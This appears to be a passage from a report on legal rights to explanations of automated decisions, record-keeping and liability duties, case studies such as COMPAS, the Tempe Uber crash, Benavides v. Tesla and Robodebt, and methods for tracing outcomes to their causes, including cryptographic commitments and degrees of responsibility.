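| What she learns | Enough under the GDPR? | Enough under the US rule? |
|---|---|---|
| She scored 580 and needed 600 | No | No |
| The model's full formula | No | No |
| "Short credit history", which made no difference | No | No |
| Missed payments | No | Only if the move was not a principal reason |
| Missed payments and a recent move | Perhaps | Yes |
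| Both marks, and that removing one would have been enough | Yes | Yes, and more than it requires |

Whether the move was a principal reason depends on how the lender measures its effect. Added to a clean file, the move lowers the score by 10 points, from 640 to 630. Added to a file that already shows missed payments, it lowers the score by 30, from 610 to 580. The word "principal" does not specify which measure to use, so a lender could use the first, decide that the move was too minor to mention, and leave the most useful piece of advice out of the applicant's letter.

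### Wider rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, so it applies even if a person makes the final decision. Partly for that reason, *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the AI Act and the GDPR, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR. People can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This wording concerns the decision rather than the model's inner workings. That is close to the philosophical view that an employer or a bank must account for relying on a system. It is uncertain how much detail Article 86 requires. Metikos and Ausloos, in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2024), studied disputes under the GDPR and argue that they raise questions of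 interpretation for the AI Act too.

The loan applicant probably cannot use Article 86, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that for credit scoring, the other law that provides it is Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, Article 18(8) entitles her to a clear explanation from the bank of how it made the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also ask for a person to review the decision.

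The US has no general right to an explanation of AI decisions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and re-enacted it in May 2026 as SB 26-189. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, requires explanations of consequential decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. The audits test how a tool treats groups, but the law does not require anyone to explain individual rejections.

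### Doubts about technical explanations

Organisations often try to meet these duties with post-hoc methods, which score how much each input mattered or search for a change to the inputs that would reverse the result. Several papers from 2026 express doubt that these methods are enough.

Górski calls the outcome a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders comply on paper and consumers learn nothing they can act on. A lender might tell a man that his age of 55 contributed 40% to his rejection. Górski thinks the law should require a justification that sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument leading from them to the refusal. He compares the lender to a Polish court, which may rely on an expert witness but cannot justify its ruling only by saying that the expert decided the case.

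A percentage is not a reason, as he says, but a justification cannot replace a faithful explanation. A bank could write a well-argued letter defending the refusal on grounds the model never used, but the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires the bank to explain the principles it actually applied.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a more technical objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish an applicant who accepts a refusal and wants to know what to change from one who says the refusal was wrong. Standard explanations may help the first, but can show the second only that the model makes a mistake *somewhere* near her case.

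Suppose the bureau counts a move as recent for exactly a year, and the applicant moved 51 weeks ago. She learns from an explanation that she would have got the loan had she moved two weeks earlier. She may reasonably think that she and an otherwise identical applicant who moved two weeks earlier should get the same answer. If so, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake might be approving the other applicant.

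Freiesleben and colleagues argue that other evidence can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is proof that the file is wrong. If the missed payments belong to someone else, the bureau's own model gives the applicant 630 and she should have the loan. To find this out, she needs to see the data and try corrected values in the model. She might also offer facts the model did not use, such as a new job with a higher salary, though she would have to show why they make her more likely to repay.

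They would also have lenders disclose whether equally good models give different answers about a person. Suppose the bureau could have trained 100 models that the evidence supported equally well, and 70 would refuse her while 30 would approve. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models get her case wrong, so picking one at random carries at least a 30% risk of error. The bank could reply that its own model gave the majority answer. The disagreement is therefore a better argument for having a person look at her case than for giving her the loan.

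Freiesleben and colleagues write that the GDPR arguably entitles people to such evidence already, and that technical explanations alone do not satisfy its right to contest. This goes further than the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. But their criticism applies less to the ruling than to the explanation methods, because the ruling starts with which of the applicant's data the bureau used. From that, she would discover that somebody else's missed payments were on her file.

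*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are fundamentally mismatched. This is too strong for a model with two inputs and four possible scores. It is more plausible for models that combine thousands of inputs, because a short letter explaining a decision has to leave out most of how the model reached it.

### Duties to keep records

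The AI Act requires records as well as explanations. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the *provider* (the developer that puts the system on the market) to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires something similar of the deployer. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

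The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked it. For a credit model, Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but does not specify their contents. A log might satisfy it without containing everything needed to rerun an applicant's case.

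None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A system lawfully on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so the logging rules might not apply to the bureau's present model for years.

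Article 86 was not postponed with them. It is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms. The right to an explanation therefore started sixteen months before the duty to keep the logs that an explanation may depend on. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them is in Article 26, so it is postponed too, and for now people may have a right to ask about a system that the AI Act does not require anyone to tell them about.

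The scope of Article 86 in the meantime is also debatable. It applies to high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which names recruitment.

Some laws also require companies to report harm. Under the AI Act, providers must report serious incidents once they have established at least a reasonable likelihood that their system caused them, even if they are not certain. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious injuries. In the US, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026,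 gives companies that develop the most capable AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

### Owing an explanation without having the evidence

According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), an organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. In the loan example, the Consumer Credit Directive requires the bank to explain its assessment, but only the bureau knows why the score was 580. The GDPR requires the bureau to explain the score, but the bank chose the cut-off of 600.

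Many AI systems involve several companies. A lender may buy software that runs on another company's servers and calls a third company's model. Piernot writes that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

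The AI Act only partly deals with this. Article 13 will require providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, but the Omnibus postponed that duty as well. Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs under each organisation's own control, so no organisation has to hold the complete record. Until the rules apply, a bank that wants the bureau's evidence has to secure it by contract. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling lets an authority see information that a company is withholding, but only if someone recorded it.

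A bank that lacks the evidence to explain its assessment still has a legal duty to do so. If it cannot, it has broken the Consumer Credit Directive, and a regulator can hold it to account. This resembles Baum and colleagues' view that people can owe an answer they are unable to give.

### Liability when nobody can explain the harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with the same lack of evidence by changing who has to prove what. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult if the product is a black box.

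If the pedestrian injured by the self-driving car that braked too late can make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

Even after disclosure, the claimant may be unable to prove her case from the technical evidence. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The directive's preamble adds that she does not have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics to show that difficulty. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

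This is the clearest sign that legislators did not think explanation was always necessary. Under these rules, the system's complexity can count against the manufacturer instead of the pedestrian. Tracing still matters under the directive, though. The pedestrian has to link her injury to the car, and a manufacturer with good logs has a much better chance of rebutting the presumption.

The directive would not help the loan applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. To seek compensation for a wrongful refusal, the applicant has to rely on data protection, discrimination or national law, and under those laws she will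 usually need to find out why the bank refused her.

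## Court cases and investigations of AI decisions

In 2014, teachers in Houston, Texas, sued their school district over computer-generated scores of their teaching, but the formula behind the scores was secret. Theirs is one of six cases below in which a court, regulator or investigator had to work out who should be held accountable for what an automated system did. Some of the systems were too simple to count as AI today, but in each case an organisation used one to make part of a decision.

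### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district bought its teachers' scores from the software company SAS. SAS's statistical model, EVAAS, estimated how much each teacher's pupils had improved on standardised tests compared with pupils across the state. A teacher could lose her job because of a low score.

SAS published the general method but kept the code secret, even from the district, so a teacher could learn roughly what the score measured but not how SAS had calculated her own.

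Nobody outside SAS could trace a score back to the data. The district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not recalculate their own. The teachers' expert witness also failed to do so, despite having much better access to the code than any teacher. The district would not promptly correct even a mistake it knew about, because each score depended on everyone else's. Correcting one meant paying SAS to rerun the scores for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

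In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed part of the case to go to trial. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away certain interests, including some jobs, without a fair procedure. Smith reasoned that a procedure is not fair if a teacher has no meaningful way to check that her score is correct. He rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores measured teaching too poorly for the district to use, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise measures. He also saw no need to make SAS reveal its code, because a court can strike down a public body's policy of basing such decisions on a secret algorithm without ordering the algorithm's disclosure.

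The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

The teachers' strongest argument in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District was about traceability, although lawyers often cite the case as a victory for explainability. To show that SAS, the company that calculated the teachers' scores, had credited her with another teacher's pupils, a teacher needed the inputs and a way to rerun the calculation. She did not need to understand the model. The district also had to answer for using the scores even though nobody ever explained them.

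### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend. Courts, prisons and parole boards in several US states have used it. It draws on the person's criminal record and a questionnaire, one version of which had 137 questions on topics such as work, housing, drug use and whether friends had been arrested. It does not ask about race. The tool converts the answers into separate scores for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. Each score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the person against a comparison group, so a score of 8 means that they rank above 70 to 80% of that group. Northpointe treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

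In 2013, Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis could see his scores and the answers behind them, but not how Northpointe had combined the answers. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers, many of which came from public records or from Loomis himself, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

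The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons other than the scores for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also include written warnings to judges that, among other things, the formula is secret, the scores describe groups and not individuals, nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as too risky.

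Such warnings give a judge reasons to trust the score less, but no way to work out how much less, or whether this particular score is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and that neither side's lawyers could answer many of the judges' questions about how it worked. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it.

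Checking the answers is also less useful than the court suggested. After a parole board denied him release, Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a very good record of rehabilitation, found a mistake in one of the answers behind his COMPAS score. Without the weights, he could not show how much the mistake had changed the score, so he could not test whether it was a but-for cause in the sense used in the loan example.

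In both Houston and Wisconsin, a company kept a formula secret from the people it affected, but the courts reached opposite results. The best explanation is that a low score could end a teacher's career more or less by itself, while the sentencing judge had to give his own reasons, which a higher court could review. This fits the philosophical view that the person or organisation relying on a system must justify the decision. The explanation is weaker if the score influenced the judge in ways he did not state, because Loomis could then contest only the stated reasons.

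### The Uber test car in Tempe

Records matter most when a decision is made in seconds. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *AI, Explain Yourself*, published in Communications of the ACM, that assessing liability requires a detailed audit trail, like the flight recorders used to investigate plane crashes. Investigators had such an audit trail when they examined a death in Tempe, Arizona.

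On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's log to reconstruct what the software had made of Herzberg:

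| Seconds before impact | Classified her as | Expected her to |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | stay out of the car's path |
| 5.2 | other object | stand still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stand still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other object, alternately | stand still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stand still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | continue along the next lane |
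| 1.5 | other object | stand still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | be fully in the car's path |

The software detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never recognised that she was crossing the road. The NTSB traced this to two features of the design. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

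The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact and did not brake immediately, because Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms. When the delay ended, the software could only sound an alert and begin to slow the car, which hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

The crash could be explained well enough from the log and the design choices that determined what the car did with each classification, without anyone having to explain why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

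The NTSB also traced the crash to decisions outside the software. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system would have avoided hitting her in 17. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

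Investigators could therefore name several causes without which the crash would not have happened. In its November 2019 report, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona's inadequate oversight of testing. But the NTSB's role is to prevent accidents, and it cannot punish anyone.

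Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state within days of the crash, and Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The records were more useful for preventing another crash than for dividing responsibility between Uber and Vasquez, which they did not settle. Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and went back to two people per car. Kun wants accountability to produce this kind of change, which would have been hard to make if nobody had known about the delay.

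### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The records of another fatal crash were harder to get. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

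Tesla's cars normally record what their systems detected before a collision and send the company a package of data called a snapshot. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla's system unpacks the snapshot, spreads the files across its servers and indexes them by two identifiers. When the plaintiffs in the case asked for the data in 2023, Tesla searched for both identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

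In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot of crash data, along with evidence that the car had transmitted it after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker found the crucial files within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory, where they were marked for deletion. He told them that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not do the same after a crash today.

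The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against the company or at least to treat the car as defective without further proof, much as the EU's new product liability rules presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. Bloom refused because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

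Once both sides had the data, they disagreed about what it meant. The plaintiffs used it to make a video that shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending.

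Their main claims concerned the design of Autopilot, and a jury could judge them without knowing how the software interpreted its camera images. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two alleged defects that the judge allowed to go to trial. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane road in this case. Autopilot also arguably did too little to keep them attentive. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the journey that ended in the crash.

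In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The damages against the company totaled $243 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Of that, $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

It is hard to know how much the crash data contributed to this outcome. The plaintiffs had been preparing for trial without the snapshot, and might have won without it because of the strikeouts. The jury also heard a great deal about how Tesla had handled the data. Tesla (2025) complained in a post-trial motion that the judge had ruled this conduct irrelevant to punitive damages, yet let the plaintiffs argue that it showed a guilty conscience. If Tesla is right about the effect on the jury, part of the award punished the company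 for failing to produce its records rather than for what they contained.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict, still listed the appeal as pending.

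### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme, which involved no secret formula or complex model, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. These benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals employers had paid over longer periods, usually a year, so the scheme divided each total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

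Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming the benefit. She has reported everything correctly. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

- Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
- Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 each.
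- If she had earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when she was claiming, her benefit would have fallen by half of A$900, or A$450.
- The scheme therefore calculates that she owes 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

She owes nothing. The calculation is correct only for people whose income was steady, and many people claim benefits because their income is irregular.

Anyone could follow this calculation once they knew about it, but people often couldn't trace their real earnings. Staff had previously done more to get these details from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they did not reply, the department could treat the average as fact and demand the money.

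The scheme was also unlawful, as officials had reason to suspect from the start. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Several forums then failed to stop the scheme:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, published a report in 2017 that left the question of legality alone. The royal commission found that officials had misled his office.
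- From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the department neither appealed against them nor changed the scheme.
- When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

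In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no proper basis for her debt. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It agreed to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct, but most had left or retired and could no longer be sanctioned under it.

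Robodebt is the clearest evidence that an explanation is not enough for accountability. In 2017 Carney could explain exactly what was wrong with the method, but he could decide only the case in front of him, and the department easily ignored the wider point. The method's simplicity did eventually help, because a court could see without expert testing of a model that average income does not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight.

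### Uber's automatic deactivations

A recent European case about drivers' accounts also involves Uber. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a fine of EUR 824 990 000 on the group's Dutch company and its American parent for conduct between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026). The complaints came from 171 drivers in France, but the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

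The authority found that Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority concluded that blocking drivers this way broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with significant effects. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

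Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* lists some grounds for suspicion that were easy to explain, including unnecessary detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Because nobody had reviewed the decisions, the authority did not have to work out whether the software was right about any particular driver. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

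Uber disputes part of this. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Good records could settle the dispute about human review. If a person reviewed each permanent deactivation, Uber should be able to show who did it, when, and what they looked at.

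The Swiss group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers request data about the decisions affecting their work, and these requests eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The group is now preparing a class action for compensation.

In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The published summary does not divide the fine between the two findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for failing to inform drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet.

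### The cases against the three claims

| Case | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | No: the district gave up using the scores although nobody had explained them | Not tested | Yes: teachers could not contest a score they had no way to check |
| *Loomis* | No, if the judge's own reasons were enough | Not tested | Probably: Loomis could not contest how COMPAS had weighed his answers |
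| Tempe crash | Not tested: investigators had a detailed log | No: the log did not settle how to divide responsibility | Yes: it revealed faults that Uber then fixed |
| *Benavides* | No for explaining the software's perception; not tested for tracing | Not tested | Probably, but the jury also heard about Tesla's handling of the data |
| Robodebt | Not tested: the method was simple | No: the scheme continued for years after a tribunal member explained the error | Yes: the court could see the error without testing a model |
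| Uber drivers | No for explaining each deactivation, if the fine survives the appeal | Not tested | Yes: drivers' requests for data led to the investigation |

The "no" answers in the second column all concern explaining the system's output. None of the cases shows that a forum can do without any tracing. The Houston teachers could at least link their scores to the district's policy, and the Dutch authority had to establish that no person had reviewed the deactivations.

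The claim that explanations and records help is harder to judge, because six well-known cases are poor evidence of how often they make a difference. For each of these cases, there may be many others in which a company had excellent records and nobody sued, or had no records and the victim gave up.

Settlements hide some of these cases. Fortune (2025) noted before the *Benavides* trial that Tesla rarely faces a jury because suits over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. Thadani and Siddiqui count at least four crash suits that the company settled before trial. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told them that they had turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla worth a lot of money. If they had accepted, the public might never have learned about the missing snapshot.

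Other cases go undiscovered because the person affected has no reason to suspect a mistake. A Houston teacher whose score was wrong but high enough to keep her job would not have sued. Some recipients of Robodebt notices paid, assuming the department's figures were right.

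## Methods for tracing an outcome to its causes

Investigators could trace the Tempe crash to a one-second braking delay because the car had kept a detailed log and they could find out what the software did with each classification. Tracing an outcome usually takes a record of what happened and a way to work out which recorded events affected the outcome. Engineers know how to keep such records, though many organisations don't keep them. Working out the causes is harder, and the methods are still unreliable for large language models and teams of AI agents.

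### What to record

An audit trail, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), is a log of the steps in a system's operation and potentially also in its design and testing. The report complained that AI systems lacked such logs. To reconstruct the refused loan, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | In the loan case | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The applicant's file as it stood that day | Checking the facts and rerunning the case |
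| Data sources | The lender that reported the missed payments | Finding out who put a mistake in the file |
| Model version | A fingerprint computed from the model's contents | Rerunning the case on the same model |
| Settings | The cut-off of 600 | Separating the bank's choice from the bureau's score |
| Output | A score of 580 and a refusal | Confirming that the rerun matches the original |
| Human action | Who approved the cut-off, and whether anyone reviewed the refusal | Finding out who has to answer, and for what |
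| Time | When each of these things happened | Putting events in order |

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which describe how it operated, and records *about* it, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. A computer can log a score of 580 automatically, but the reason for setting the cutoff at 600 is available only if someone recorded it, for example in the minutes of a meeting.

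The data sources are often outside the company's control. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's code, draws on what Singh, Cobbe and Norval call *decision provenance*, the idea that accountability requires following data between organisations, not just inspecting the model. In the loan case, this means following the data from the bank to the bureau and then to an earlier lender. According to the audit, existing research describes what should be traceable but doesn't show where tracing fails in a large recommender system in real use.

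Even complete records may not let an investigator reproduce an output. The credit model gives 580 every time, but a language model's output is usually partly random. Programmers can make random choices repeatable by generating them from one starting number, called a seed, and keeping the seed. This may still fail with a language model on a shared server, because the other requests the server is handling can cause tiny rounding differences. The investigator may then have to run the case many times and measure how often it goes wrong.

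### Proving that everyone got the same procedure

In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll turned the traceability principles in policy documents from around the world into a list of technical requirements, and found gaps between those requirements and the available tools. Kroll and several co-authors had earlier worked on the narrower problem of how a company could keep its model secret while showing the people it judges that it used the same model for everyone. Publishing the code would not be enough, because nobody could tell whether the company had actually run it.

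Their solution uses two tools from cryptography. A *commitment* is a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the contents from the string, and whoever sealed the envelope cannot swap the contents later without being caught. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The credit bureau could use them like this:

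1. Before the applications arrive, it publishes a commitment to its model.
2. For each applicant, it publishes commitments to her file and her score.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed model, applied to the sealed file, gives the sealed score.
4. If she sues, a court can order the bureau to open the envelopes and can check that the contents match.

Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the bureau's model or anybody's file. The bureau can't secretly use a harsher model on people it dislikes or replace a discriminatory model after a complaint. It could still destroy what it needs to open an envelope, but everyone would see that it had failed to open it, and a court could assume that the contents would have counted against the bureau.

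This provides real accountability without explaining the model, but it is limited. A Houston teacher would have learned that SAS used one formula for the whole district, but not whether it had credited her with the right pupils. A bureau can also apply a terrible rule consistently. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and co-authors that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

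The tools are most attractive where publication is impossible. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies them to surveillance court orders, which would be useless if the target knew about them. Judges, police and technology companies would publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent, while the public would see only totals. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules themselves are secret.

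Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. One machine learning project, which its researchers described for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had not yet scaled the method beyond logistic regression, a simple type of model, though one that lenders have long used for credit scores.

### When the but-for test fails

Once an investigator has the records, the obvious way to look for causes is the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well at the bank's cut-off of 600. The applicant would have scored 610 without the move and 630 without the missed payments, so each counts as a cause of the applicant falling short.

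If the cut-off rises to 635, the bank refuses her with both marks on her file, and it would still refuse her if it ignored only the move or only the missed payments. Neither mark passes the but-for test, although with a clean file she would score 640 and get the loan. The test fails because each mark is enough for a refusal by itself.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2003), use an election to illustrate a problem with the but-for test. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is a but-for cause of the victory. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference, so by that test nobody caused the victory.

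Their solution builds on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl. A factor can be a cause even if the outcome does not actually depend on it, provided the outcome would depend on it if certain other things had been different. In the 11–0 election, if five supporters had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Similarly, at a cut-off of 635, the missed payments would have decided whether the applicant got the loan if her file had not included the move.

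Without some restriction on the imagined changes, almost anything would count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore require, roughly, that the outcome stay the same under those changes as long as the factor is present, even if any of the steps between the factor and the outcome are held as they actually happened. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on her throw. Billy's throw isn't a cause because his rock never hit the bottle, and the requirement must still be met when that fact is held fixed.

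A bank may run a fraud check before it looks at the credit score. If the fraud check rejects an application that the score would also have rejected, the fraud check caused the refusal. An investigator can find this out only if the log records which check ran first and whether the second one ran.

### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition makes each voter a cause of both victories, but a voter in the 6–5 election seems to matter more. Chockler and Halpern measure this with a *degree of responsibility*:

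degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each supporter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election k is 5, so each has a degree of 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The applicant's file stays the same in every row of this table, and only the bank's cut-off changes:

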